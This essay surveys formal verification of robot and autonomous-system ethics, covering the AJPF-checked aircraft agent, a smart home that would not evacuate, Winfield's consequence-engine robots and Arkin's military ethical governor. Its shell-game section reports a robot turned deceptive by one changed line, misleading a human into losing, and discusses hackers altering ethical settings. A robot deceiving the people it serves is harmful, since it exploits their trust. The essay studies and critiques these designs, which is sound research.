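To verify the agent, the team used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. Its property language adds the operator $B$, "the agent believes", to temporal logic, and writes $\Box$ for "at every point". In the intruder scenario, $\varphi_1$ is the turn-right rule, $\varphi_2$ the 500-foot rule, $\varphi_3$ the concern about objects on the ground and $\varphi_4$ the concern about other aircraft. The team verified four properties:

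$$\Box(B\,\text{concern}(\varphi_1) \rightarrow B\,\text{others violate}([\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3, \varphi_4]))$$

$$\Box(B\,\text{concern}(\varphi_2) \rightarrow B\,\text{others violate}([\varphi_2, \varphi_3, \varphi_4]))$$

$$\Box(B\,\text{concern}(\varphi_3) \rightarrow B\,\text{others violate}([\varphi_3, \varphi_4]))$$

$$\Box(B\,\text{concern}(\varphi_4) \rightarrow B\,\text{others violate}([\varphi_4]))$$

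Here "concern" means the selected plan violates the concern in brackets, and "others violate" means every untried plan violates at least one concern on the list. Under the last formula, the agent picks a plan that risks hitting an aircraft only if it believes all the untried plans risk that too.

The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail and the agent might have to try them all. This produced 54 states, and each property took 21 to 25 seconds to verify on an ordinary desktop computer.

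These four formulas would not catch every violation of the policy's order. A faulty agent that chose the emergency landing before returning to base, which is the wrong order under the policy, would still satisfy all four, because returning to base violates $\varphi_4$ and $\varphi_4$ is on all four lists. The formulas do exclude worse mistakes, such as returning to base before trying the left turn. Dennis and colleagues write that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option, and such properties would be needed to catch the emergency-landing fault.

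The team also ran a more general check, which Dennis and Slavkovik describe in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*. A stand-in for the planner generated plans with every combination of violations. The checker confirmed that the agent selected a plan with a violation only if all the others had a more serious one. This result doesn't depend on the three plans in the table, so it is better evidence that the agent can handle plans nobody had written in advance.

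*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, whereas the tools used on the ALMI robot checked its design. For the decision program, at least, this leaves no gap between design and code where errors could arise. But the team had to give the agent extra beliefs solely so that AJPF could check its ethics, which they call undesirable because such beliefs could affect how the program runs. They also leave open whether the method works for larger systems.

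### What the proof leaves out

The conference paper concludes that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices". The abstract of the 2016 article claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof covers the step from the agent's beliefs, annotated plans and policy to its choice, so it would still hold if all three were wrong.

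If the sensors miss a person on the runway, the agent will choose correctly among plans that don't account for her. The annotations are just as important, because a person or a program has to predict that a left turn will hit the runway lights. The prototype had no real planner to do this, so the researchers wrote the plans and their violations by hand for each scenario. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that researchers in machine ethics generally assume the ethical reasoner will receive such information, but seldom state this assumption.

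In a second scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. If it turns left, it will probably damage itself and some runway lights. If it turns right, it may damage itself and hit a member of staff who has strayed too close. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead of it. The agent's choice depends on its policy, which ranks the severity of damage to the aircraft itself at 1, airport hardware at 2, people at 3 and manned aircraft at 4, so it turns left.

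The paper's program listing reverses these ranks, giving 4 to the unmanned aircraft and 1 to the manned aircraft. This is probably a mistake, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But under the paper's convention, an agent using the printed ranks would drive straight at the manned aircraft, and the model checker would confirm that it had followed its policy.

The researchers developed the scenarios in discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Under their general policy, damage to property is less serious than damage to the aircraft, but the brake-failure policy reverses that order, and the researchers don't explain why. Perhaps runway lights matter more than most property because other aircraft depend on them. That would be a reasonable judgement, but the researchers made it and the agent only applied it.

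The fallback also runs only after the ordinary plans fail. A human pilot can see that a right turn would be disastrous and go left at once, but Ethan's agent tries the legal manoeuvre before it considers breaking the rule. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) states that this approach assumes testing or verification has already made normal operation ethical. A care robot built this way would not help the user who chokes at the table, because its plan for cooking pasta would still be working and it would not call the ethical planner.

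The word "unforeseen" in the conference paper's title therefore applies to the plans, which can be new, but not to the contexts (here, the phases of a flight). As Nallur objected, the designers must foresee every context, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this. If two contexts overlap and each has its own ranking, the agent may face two concerns that nobody has ranked against each other. For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggest that the details could come from the place itself. For instance, a program representing an airport could send an arriving aircraft a definition of what counts as harming people there. They left this for future work.

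### The smart home that would not evacuate

The aircraft's policy was at least short enough to read. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use an example from their own work to argue against having the people affected read and approve a machine's policy and then verifying only that the machine obeys it.

They had programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Under this doctrine, an action is permissible if its good consequences outweigh the bad ones, the agent intends some good and nothing bad, and no bad consequence is the means to a good one. They used Juno, a new version of HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agent). HERA represents a situation as a set of causal statements and gives each consequence a numerical value.

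In the example, the house is on fire at night. People being safe is worth 10, and having the lights on costs 1 because it uses electricity. The causal statements are common sense:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it's daytime.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

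The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, for a total value of 9, but it did not. HERA counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, nobody could see, leave or be safe, so the lights were a cause of people's safety. They were also a bad consequence, because their value was −1. Turning them on would therefore have been a bad means to a good end, which the doctrine forbids whatever the values involved.

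A householder could have approved every line of this model without noticing the problem. Dennis and Fisher admit that they missed it too, because they hadn't fully grasped the doctrine's conditions. The team that built Juno couldn't agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate result of the lights being on. It would then be a side effect, since people could still see even if the lights somehow used no electricity.

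The published example, a simplified version, appears to need another repair. The doctrine requires at least one intended consequence to have a positive value. The model lists people leaving the house as the intended result of an evacuation, but it gives the 10 points to people being safe, which it doesn't list as intended. Unless leaving has some value that the paper omits, the house would not evacuate people even in daylight.

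### Two kinds of property to prove

Dennis and Fisher would like to prove that a system always does the right thing, but people disagree about what that is in many dilemmas. They propose two kinds of property that engineers can state. One is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always picks the option its theory ranks least unethical. The aircraft formulas express properties of this kind. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) checks the same kind of property for a robot's consequence engine, which simulates outcomes before the robot acts. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* derives such properties systematically from a rule that orders conflicting moral rules.

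The other kind is that the program chooses correctly in specific scenarios where people know the right choice. The smart home should evacuate in a fire whether it is day or night. An aircraft that is low on fuel should land on a public road only if no empty field is available, and the model checker confirmed that the program does this for every combination of available landing sites. Scenario checks would catch the fault in the smart home, and a householder approving the program could understand them without studying the doctrine of double effect.

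These checks work best where there is no moral disagreement, so they don't help with the fallen user who refuses an ambulance. Dennis and Fisher suggest also using them in systems that learn their users' values over time. Such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and warn someone if the values it had learned led to strange choices. ALMI's designers left open the problem of adapting a robot to its user without losing the formal guarantees, and this rechecking would partly address it.

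Dennis and Fisher asked other researchers to identify further properties more systematically. Some later work covers both their categories in one formalism. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) specifies and checks ethical decision models using Petri nets, which are diagrams of conditions and events with an exact mathematical meaning. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults in SLEEC rules. According to *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), Priya and Rao chose fairness and explainability as their properties and tested them on systems including a loan-prediction program.

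Drechsler and Plump's proposal is similar to Ethan. Their program compares actions by counting violations at each level of priority, starting with the highest. The proposal adds hard constraints, which the program may break only when every option breaks one. The program also reports ties so that a person can decide, instead of picking an option arbitrarily. This is useful when there is time to ask, but there is no time when an aircraft's brakes have failed.

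Drechsler and Plump give sample priorities of 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm and 70 for respecting autonomy. If the robot's software labels waiting as a danger to life or a serious harm, the robot calls for help despite the fallen user's refusal. Otherwise, it respects her refusal, because only calling would violate any of the three priorities. The decision therefore depends on a true-or-false label that another part of the robot must supply. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision may still be inappropriate if the software has misclassified the situation.

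### The brake failure in two other logics

Ranking concerns is one way to express ethics in logic. Dennis and Slavkovik's survey describes several others but doesn't apply them to a common example. The aircraft with failed brakes can serve as that example.

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. If designers wrote each of the aircraft's concerns as a prohibition, all three routes would be forbidden and the logic would not help choose between them. Designers would have to add contrary-to-duty rules, which state what to do once a duty has been broken, such as "if you must hit something, hit the lights". Such a rule applies only after the rule above it has been violated, whereas all of Ethan's concerns apply at once and the ranking decides between them. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, instead classify actions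 as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and model-check the result. To get the left turn, designers using this approach would have to classify it as permissible when the brakes have failed.

HERA can apply more than one ethical theory to the same model. Under utilitarianism, it picks the action with the highest total value, which would be the left turn if the values assigned were at all sensible. These values could also reflect how many people are in danger, which Ethan's ranks can't.

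Under the doctrine of double effect, the result depends on what causes what. Suppose the intended good is the safety of the people in the manned aircraft. The left turn is permissible because the broken lights are a side effect, and the turn would save those people even if the lights weren't there. But hitting the member of staff on the right would also be a side effect. If the manned aircraft carried enough passengers to outweigh one life, the doctrine would also permit the right turn, and it provides no way to rank the two turns.

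If the aircraft could stop only by steering into a fence, Ethan's agent would do so. HERA would forbid it if the model counted the damage to the fence as what stopped the aircraft, even if that damage cost far less than the runway lights. The damage would then be the means of saving people, and the smart home kept its lights off for the same reason.

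## Robots that simulate the outcome before they act

The researchers who verified the unmanned aircraft wrote down by hand what each plan would put at risk. A robot could instead work out the risks itself by simulating each action before it moves. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that does this and tested whether it could keep other robots out of a hole.

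They explain the idea with a thought experiment. A robot and a woman are both heading for a deep hole in the ground. The robot can sense the hole and the woman, and it has four possible actions. Its software includes a consequence engine, which estimates what each action would lead to. The engine and the modules around it run a loop:

1. List the actions the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each one, including what the woman will do meanwhile.
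3. Score the result for the robot and for the woman, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. Select an action by applying a rule to the scores.

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the woman | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | the robot is safe, the woman falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | they collide at low speed |
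| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the robot is safe, the woman falls in |

If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action with the lowest score for her. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, although two other actions would have kept the robot safe.

Winfield and his co-authors point out how well this matches Asimov's First Law. Their robot has limits that Asimov left out. It considers only one hazard and looks only ten seconds ahead. The designers made the moral judgement when they chose the scores. They scored a collision as 4 and a fall as 10, and gave no score to overriding the woman's own choice of path.

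### One robot in danger, then two

The team used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena about two metres across. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A, named after Asimov, ran the consequence engine and had a goal on the far side of the hole. Robot H, which stood in for the human, drove straight at the hole. It could not detect the hole and swerved only when its infra-red sensors picked up an obstacle, so Robot A could keep it from falling in by moving into its path.

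Cameras tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations. The engine repeated its simulations every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half second it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to test about 30 actions for ten seconds each. Each action was a drive by A to one of 30 points on a grid. Instead of using the simple scores in the table, the engine scored each point by how near it was to A's goal. If the simulation showed H in imminent danger, a second, stronger score favoured points near H.

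Robot A avoided the hole every time it was alone, and whenever H was present, A intercepted H and then continued to its goal. The team then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Winfield (2014) reports in *On internal models, part 2* that A saved one of the two in 16 of 33 runs and both in three. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had time to reach one.

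The videos showed A dithering. It started towards one robot, detected that the other was in danger too, and changed course, sometimes until it was too late to save either. The engine keeps no memory from one half second to the next. This helps in the ordinary case, because each new simulation corrects the errors of the last as A closes in on H, but it also leaves the program with no record that a rescue is under way. The 19 successes came from slight variations in where and when the robots started. One of them sometimes triggered the alarm first, and A rescued it before the other affected A's behaviour.

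The team decided against adding a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to decide whom A should save first, but a weaker one for letting A abandon a rescue halfway, since hardly any ethicist would prefer losing both. Even a crude rule like "finish what you started" would probably have saved at least one robot in most of those 14 runs.

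### Checking the selection step

Trials like these can't cover every case, so Winfield joined the group that had verified the aircraft. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a program that their model checker, AJPF, could search. The new program filters the available actions. For a type of actor $h$ and a set of actions $A$, it keeps

$$\text{best}(h, A) = \{a \in A : \text{harm}(h, a) \le \text{harm}(h, a') \text{ for every } a' \in A\}$$

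where $\text{harm}(h, a)$ adds up the severity of everything that action $a$ would do to actors of that type. The program applies the filter for humans first, and then for robots among the actions that remain. With the scores in the table, the first filter leaves only "ahead and right". Because the program adds up the harm to all humans together, it tends to keep the number of people hurt low, but it can't tell one human from another.

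To test the selection step alone, the researchers gave it four unnamed actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. AJPF checked all 65,536 cases and confirmed that the program selects an action that drops the human in the hole only if every other action does too. It confirmed similar statements for the other outcomes.

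They also reproduced the dilemma with two humans on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF could not show that the humans always stayed out of the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. But AJPF did show that no human fell in if the robot believed she was in danger and believed it had a safe path to her.

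A second checker, PRISM, calculated that human 1 never fell into the hole, while human 2 fell in 71.875 per cent of the time. On the first step neither human was in danger yet, so the robot went as close to its goal as it safely could. This always took it to the same far corner, where the hole blocked its way to human 2. Winfield had wanted ethicists to choose between two victims, but here the difference in risk was an accidental result of a rule about distance to the goal.

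Dennis and colleagues note that the program can't let a disaster for the robot outweigh a slight inconvenience for a human. It also evaluates an outcome the same way in every context, which they expect to be too simple for homes where privacy conflicts with a duty to report. Because it simulates one action at a time, it may choose a harmless step that leaves only bad options afterwards. The program they verified was also new, rather than the Python code that had driven the e-pucks.

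### An ethical layer on walking robots

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, narrowed that gap. They worked with NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, and put an "ethical layer" between the software that picks a task, such as walking to an object, and the software that moves the legs. The layer has four modules:

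- The simulation module predicts where each task would leave the robot and the human.
- The planner module proposes new tasks if every existing one would leave the human too close to danger.
- The ethical decision module compares the tasks and selects one.
- The "ethical black box" records positions, scores, beliefs and the rules applied, with the time of each.

The planner lets the layer generate tasks as well as veto them. Without it, the layer could never rescue anybody, because the ordinary controller wouldn't generate the task of walking into someone's path. The planner takes the human's predicted path, finds the first point on it that the robot can reach in time, and adds two points further along.

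The decision module is a small BDI agent, like the one in the aircraft, and it follows Asimov's laws. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws as a familiar code to test with and don't recommend them. The module first compares how close two tasks would bring the human to danger. If both keep her beyond a set distance, it treats them as equally safe for her and compares how well they obey an order, then how much danger they pose to the robot. The choice of distances therefore partly determines the moral decision. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for danger to the robot would make it more likely to protect itself.

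One NAO stood in for the human and the other ran the ethical layer. The arena contained a dangerous object and a safe one.

| Scenario | The stand-in human | The ethical robot's destination | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stood still | the dangerous object, as its own goal | went to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | stood still | the dangerous object, on the human's order | obeyed |
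| Rescue | walked towards danger | the safe object, as its own goal | stopped the human, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue against orders | walked towards danger | the dangerous object, on the human's order | stopped the human, then obeyed |
| Rescue with extra rules | walked towards danger | the safe object, as its own goal | waited in the human's path, then went to the safe object |

The extra rules deal with bad predictions. In the ordinary rescue, the robot misjudged walking times and reached the human from the side. While the human is still far from danger, one of the extra rules favours the meeting point where the robot can wait longest. With this rule, the robot stood directly in the human's path. But the team had also shortened the danger distances from 1.5 metres to 1 metre to let the rule operate in a small arena, so this scenario doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

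Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration of each scenario, which they call representative of several trials. No scenario includes a second human in danger, so they did not test the new design on the dilemma that made the e-puck dither.

The black box is the more convincing result. For each rescue, it records which meeting points the robot considered, how each one scored and which comparison determined its choice. If a care robot called an ambulance against its user's wishes, her family could use such a record to find out why.

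Under this ordering, a user's safety ranks above her orders, so if she fell and said "don't call anyone", the robot would override her whenever the simulation predicted enough harm. The simulation also assumes that people walk in straight lines towards objects, don't know which objects are dangerous, and stop when the robot comes within half a metre. The robot would therefore block a woman walking up to a smoking cooker to switch it off.

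### Three days to prove three tasks

This time the researchers did not rewrite the decision module by hand. Software translated its Python code into a model for AJPF, which tried every combination of inputs. The property for the First Law is

$$\Box(B\,\text{current}(t_1) \rightarrow \neg(t_2 \prec_{hd} t_1))$$

The formula means that the robot never chooses task $t_1$ if $t_2$ would keep the human safer. The paper prints the last two tasks in the opposite order, which under its own definition of $\prec_{hd}$ would forbid the robot from choosing the safer task. This is presumably a misprint, because the explanation beside the formula gives the sensible reading.

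With two tasks to choose from, the checker explored 1,192 states and confirmed each of the three laws in under a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week. The team also tried to prove that the robot always ends up with a task, but the checker quickly found a counterexample. It had supplied circular comparisons, with the first task better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. No task is best in that case, so the module selects none.

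Comparisons between real distances can't form a cycle, so Bremner and colleagues added the assumption that the comparisons are consistent. Checking each law then took between 64 and 76 hours and covered about 1.7 million states. The researchers give informal arguments for the assumption and suggest that a monitor could check for violations while the robot runs.

Bremner and colleagues regard checking three tasks as enough because the planner adds three. But in the ordinary rescue the module compared five, the two objects and three meeting points. A consistent ranking of three tasks will very probably work for five as well, though the checker did not establish this. The proof also does not cover the tracking, the simulation or the planner. They accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, and claim only to show that it acts for the right reasons.

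Later projects took up some of these limits. Dennis mentions two of them in her 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*. In a design by Rafael Cardoso and others, separate programs judge safety, privacy, dignity and politeness, and an arbiter combines their judgements. Simon Kolker and others developed a method for making decisions under uncertainty. Dennis still lists how to reason about sequences of actions among her open questions.

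### One line of code in a shell game

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) deliberately reversed a robot's priorities, which Nallur feared a typing error could do. They imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision reveals which cup hides the ball.

In the laboratory, two floor buttons replaced the cups and two NAO robots played Walter and the woman. Walter knew which button won. Its five options were to do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one. Once a second it worked out from the woman's direction which button she was heading for, and simulated all five options. It assumed she would go wherever it pointed.

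Each simulated outcome received a value $q_h$ for the woman and $q_r$ for the robot, close to 1 for ending up far from the losing button and close to 0 for ending up on it. One line of code turned these into the value $q$ that the robot tried to maximize, and the researchers changed only that line.

| The line of code | If she heads for the winning button | If she heads for the losing button |
|---|---|---|
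| $q = q_h$ (helpful) | Walter does nothing | Walter points to the winning button and she switches |
| $q = q_r$ (competitive) | Walter goes there itself and blocks her | Walter takes the winning button and lets her lose |
| $q = -q_h$ (deceptive) | Walter points to the losing button and she switches | Walter does nothing |

All three robots use the same predictions about the woman. Predictions accurate enough to help her are also accurate enough to cheat her, and the difference between a robot that helps and one that cheats can be as small as a minus sign. The deception worked every time partly because the stand-in believed whatever Walter told her. A person would presumably stop believing Walter after a loss or two.

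Vanderelst and Winfield consider who should be able to edit a robot's values. A manufacturer could build in subtle behaviour that exploits its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Users or technicians could choose bad settings, by mistake or deliberately, so Vanderelst and Winfield would give neither group access to them. Hackers worry them most, because someone who changed the ethical settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars could turn it into a weapon. Encryption would help, as would authenticating the ethical rules with a secure server and disabling them if the check fails, but a determined attacker could steal the keys. They seriously doubt whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

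The experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion. The deceptive Walter is effective because it can predict people, and a driverless car needs that ability anyway to avoid pedestrians. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that explicit ethics puts a robot's conduct under the control of a few rules, which gives an attacker an easy target. That is true, but a few rules are also easy to inspect. A check like the one Bremner and colleagues ran should catch the minus sign at once, if somebody runs it after every change.

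Locking the settings would also limit how far robots can adapt to each user, which ALMI's designers want them to do. The curtain-opening robot lets users decide which clothes count as being dressed. It seems reasonable to let users adjust such details but to require a fresh check before anyone changes whose interests count. People outside the company would have to write the property for that check, since a manufacturer that wrote both the code and the property could pass with any values it liked.

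### A robot that cannot doubt itself

Some press coverage of the hole experiment asked whether the robot was ethical. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) discuss this coverage in *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots* and argue that it is misleading to suggest that the robot made ethical decisions. They grant that computers make decisions, in the sense of choosing between options, but they think an ethical decision must also be part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise.

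Sharkey explains their argument that ethical decision-making requires an openness to self-doubt, which they call an "elenchus experience", after the Greek word for Socrates' method of cross-examination. For a machine, this means sensing something of the world, having a function that measures how acceptable the current situation is, and being able to reprogram itself to do better next time.

Robot A senses its surroundings and scores outcomes, but it can't reprogram itself and keeps no record of its decisions or their results, so it would start a 34th run exactly as it started the first. The 14 failed runs illustrate the objection well, because a person who had let two people fall by running back and forth between them would think about it for years and act differently if it happened again.

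Winfield's 2014 paper calls the robot "minimally ethical" but denies that it is ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. In reply to a reader of his blog, Winfield went further and called the robot "in a sense" pathological, since it has no choice but to behave as programmed. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* defends the robot more positively, arguing that if consequences matter at all in moral deliberation, the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than that the robot can choose the right action all things considered.

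On this reading, the two sides disagree mainly about whether "ethical" may describe behaviour alone, and hardly at all about the robot. Sharkey, who thinks the work is about safety, would rather drop the word. Miller and his co-authors have a point about the public, because few newspaper readers will notice the word "minimally". But their three abilities are not a very selective test for machines, since a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a better route around furniture could have all three.

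The third ability also conflicts with the rest of this work. A robot that rewrote its own measure of what is acceptable would invalidate Bremner and colleagues' proof, which took days of computing time. The robot would also become one more party able to change its values, and Vanderelst and Winfield already worry about the others. The black box is a compromise in which the robot records its decisions and people do the doubting and revising. Miller and colleagues could fairly reply that the ethical decisions then belong to those people, but that seems acceptable for a robot whose job is to keep someone from falling into a hole.

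## A governor on a military robot's use of force

Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an ethical governor for armed robots with US Army funding. Like the ethical layer on the walking robots, the governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. It deals only with proposals to use lethal force, and can allow a strike, block it, or change the weapon or the aim.

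Arkin borrowed the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. When one part of the robot's software decides to attack a target, the governor checks that decision before the robot fires. If the governor blocks the attack, the robot resumes its mission, and the planning software and the human operator both receive the rule that prohibited the attack.

The standard of right conduct comes from the laws of war and rules of engagement. The laws of war are international, change slowly, and include the ban on attacking hospitals. Rules of engagement are a military's own instructions on when its forces may or must use force in a particular conflict or mission.

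### How a proposed strike passes the tests

Programmers store each rule as a "constraint". It records whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where the rule comes from, whether it is switched on, what it means in English, and a logical formula for the machine. The ban on attacking cultural property has this formula:

```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission. Constraints from the laws of war go into a long-term memory, which nobody can change without "two-key" permission. Constraints from the rules of engagement go into a short-term memory for the current mission.

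The tests run only while the robot has authority to use lethal force and somebody has assumed responsibility for it. They come in a fixed order:

1. The software turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "target within kill zone".
2. It checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the strike.
3. It checks the obligations. If none applies, it blocks the strike.
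4. It looks for a weapon and a release point that would keep the expected damage to civilians and buildings within a limit. If it finds none, it blocks the strike.

Write $F$ for the active prohibitions, $O$ for the active obligations and $n$ for the military necessity of hitting the target. The governor permits a strike only if

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigvee_{o \in O} o\Big) \wedge \big(\text{damage} \le \text{limit}(n)\big)$$

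The middle term makes the governor stricter than one might expect. The robot fires only when a rule requires it, while a soldier is often permitted to shoot when not required to.

### A convoy beside a hospital

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy inside its kill zone. A hospital is to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The aircraft's ordinary software proposes an attack. The team had programmed it to do this for every identified enemy so that the governor would have proposals to evaluate.

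No prohibition applies to the convoy at its current location, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does. The remaining test, the fourth, uses two tables. One sets the worst collateral damage that each level of military necessity can justify.

| Military necessity | Worst collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | low |
| 3 or 4 | medium |
| 5 | high |

The other describes the weapons. Both tables contain made-up values for the demonstration.

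| Weapon | Chance of neutralizing a small convoy | Radius of damage to buildings | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 feet | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 feet | 2,000 feet |

The convoy has a military necessity of 2, so the governor may accept only low collateral damage. It starts with the GBU-12, the most effective weapon, and tries release points in turn. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, because attacking hospitals is prohibited, and those that would damage the apartment building, because that would exceed the damage limit. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and permits the strike.

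If a commander raised the convoy's necessity to 5, the limit would no longer protect the apartment building, but striking the hospital would still be forbidden. Arkin's team first calls the necessity of these targets "relatively low" and later "moderate", and raising it by just one step on the scale would allow medium damage.

The governor, which the team also describes as minimizing casualties, does so only among the release points for one weapon. The program moves to a smaller weapon only if the larger one has no acceptable release point, so in this scenario it never evaluated the Hellfires. If each missile's chance is independent of the others, the sample figures give all four together a 59 per cent chance of neutralizing the convoy ($1 - 0.8^4$), with no danger to a taxi more than 20 feet from the impact. Whether to accept 59 per cent instead of 90 to spare the people in the taxi is a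 moral judgement, but here it was determined by the order in which the program searched the weapons.

### What the simulations left out

In the other published scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. A cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the strike. Most people would probably approve, but the formula refers to the place, not the funeral. If the soldiers were burying a comrade in an open field, this prohibition would not apply, and the decision would depend on the other rules and on how many civilians were nearby.

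Both scenarios give the governor correct statements about the scene and test what it does with them. Arkin's team called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research, and had not yet settled how the robot would combine its own observations with outside intelligence. The program is written to block a strike on enemies who surrender or are wounded, and to notify friendly forces to take them prisoner. However, neither scenario includes such an enemy, and a surrender may be harder to recognise than a hospital.

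Two scenarios are also far fewer than the thousands of cases that the model checker covered for Winfield's robots, and they don't compare the governor with soldiers, even though the aim was to outperform them. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes the conclusion of Arkin's report, which states that aim and calls the first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

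### Why Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers

In The World (2013), Arkin bases his research on two premises: that war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems in it. He thinks battle now often moves too fast for people to make fully informed decisions about lethal force, and he cites a Surgeon General's report on soldiers' ethical infractions. He expects a robot to behave more ethically than people do, though not perfectly.

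Sharkey lists his six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can sacrifice itself. It may have better sensors than a person. Its designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement. It would not fall into "scenario fulfilment", the habit of interpreting a situation to fit one's expectations. It can combine information from several sources faster than a person can, and it can monitor and report how others behave on the battlefield.

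The first reason is the most convincing. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't slow down, whereas a robot can wait, because only a machine is at risk. But a remotely operated robot has the same advantage. The governor also offers some support for the fourth reason, because it recomputes its statements about the scene in every cycle instead of keeping earlier ones. Its categories are fixed, though, so it will use them even to describe a scene that fits none of them.

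Arkin's later work suggests that leaving emotions out of a robot has disadvantages too, since guilt may be useful enough to imitate. His laboratory built an "ethical adaptor", which uses moral emotions to change a robot's behaviour in response to what its actions have caused. Hyman also links to a video on incorporating guilt in an autonomous robot.

### Rules that a programmer can't write down

The philosopher Andreas Matthias attacked the whole idea in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). Sharkey reports that one of his objections is that many of the rules are unclear. Under a rule of engagement for Kosovo, soldiers could use minimum force, including opening fire, against a person who was unlawfully endangering life or about to do so, if there was no other way to prevent it. A robot following this rule would have to know what the person intends, whether the act is unlawful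 and whether anything short of shooting would work.

The Kosovo rule also doesn't fit the governor's format, because it states what soldiers *may* do. The governor stores only prohibitions and obligations, and it lets the robot fire only when an obligation applies. A programmer would have to either leave the rule out, so that the robot never fires on the basis of it, or change "may" to "must". A soldier with permission to shoot can still hold fire because he thinks a boy with a rifle is about to run away, but a robot obliged to shoot would not have that discretion.

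Matthias also argues that the rules contradict each other. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he cites two more Kosovo rules from Arkin's book. One protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, and the other makes an enemy aircraft flying in enemy territory a legitimate target. He reads the second as covering airliners controlled by the enemy's civil aviation authority.

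The governor handles this example by checking prohibitions first. If its software recognises an airliner as civilian, it holds fire whatever the other rule requires, and it does the same whenever a prohibition conflicts with an obligation. This makes the governor easier to specify than the ALMI robot, which could break a rule by not calling for help. But the minimum-force rule exists for cases where somebody will die unless a soldier shoots, and in those cases a governor that resolves every doubt by doing nothing would let the victim die.

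### Governor or adviser

Matthias's other main objection is that the governor is really an ethical adviser, because commanders can adjust or override it when they consider military necessity high enough. The design supports this objection. Each constraint has an on-off switch, which Arkin's team intended partly for operator overrides. A commander may not need the switch, because raising a target's necessity from 2 to 5 loosens the damage limit while every rule stays in force.

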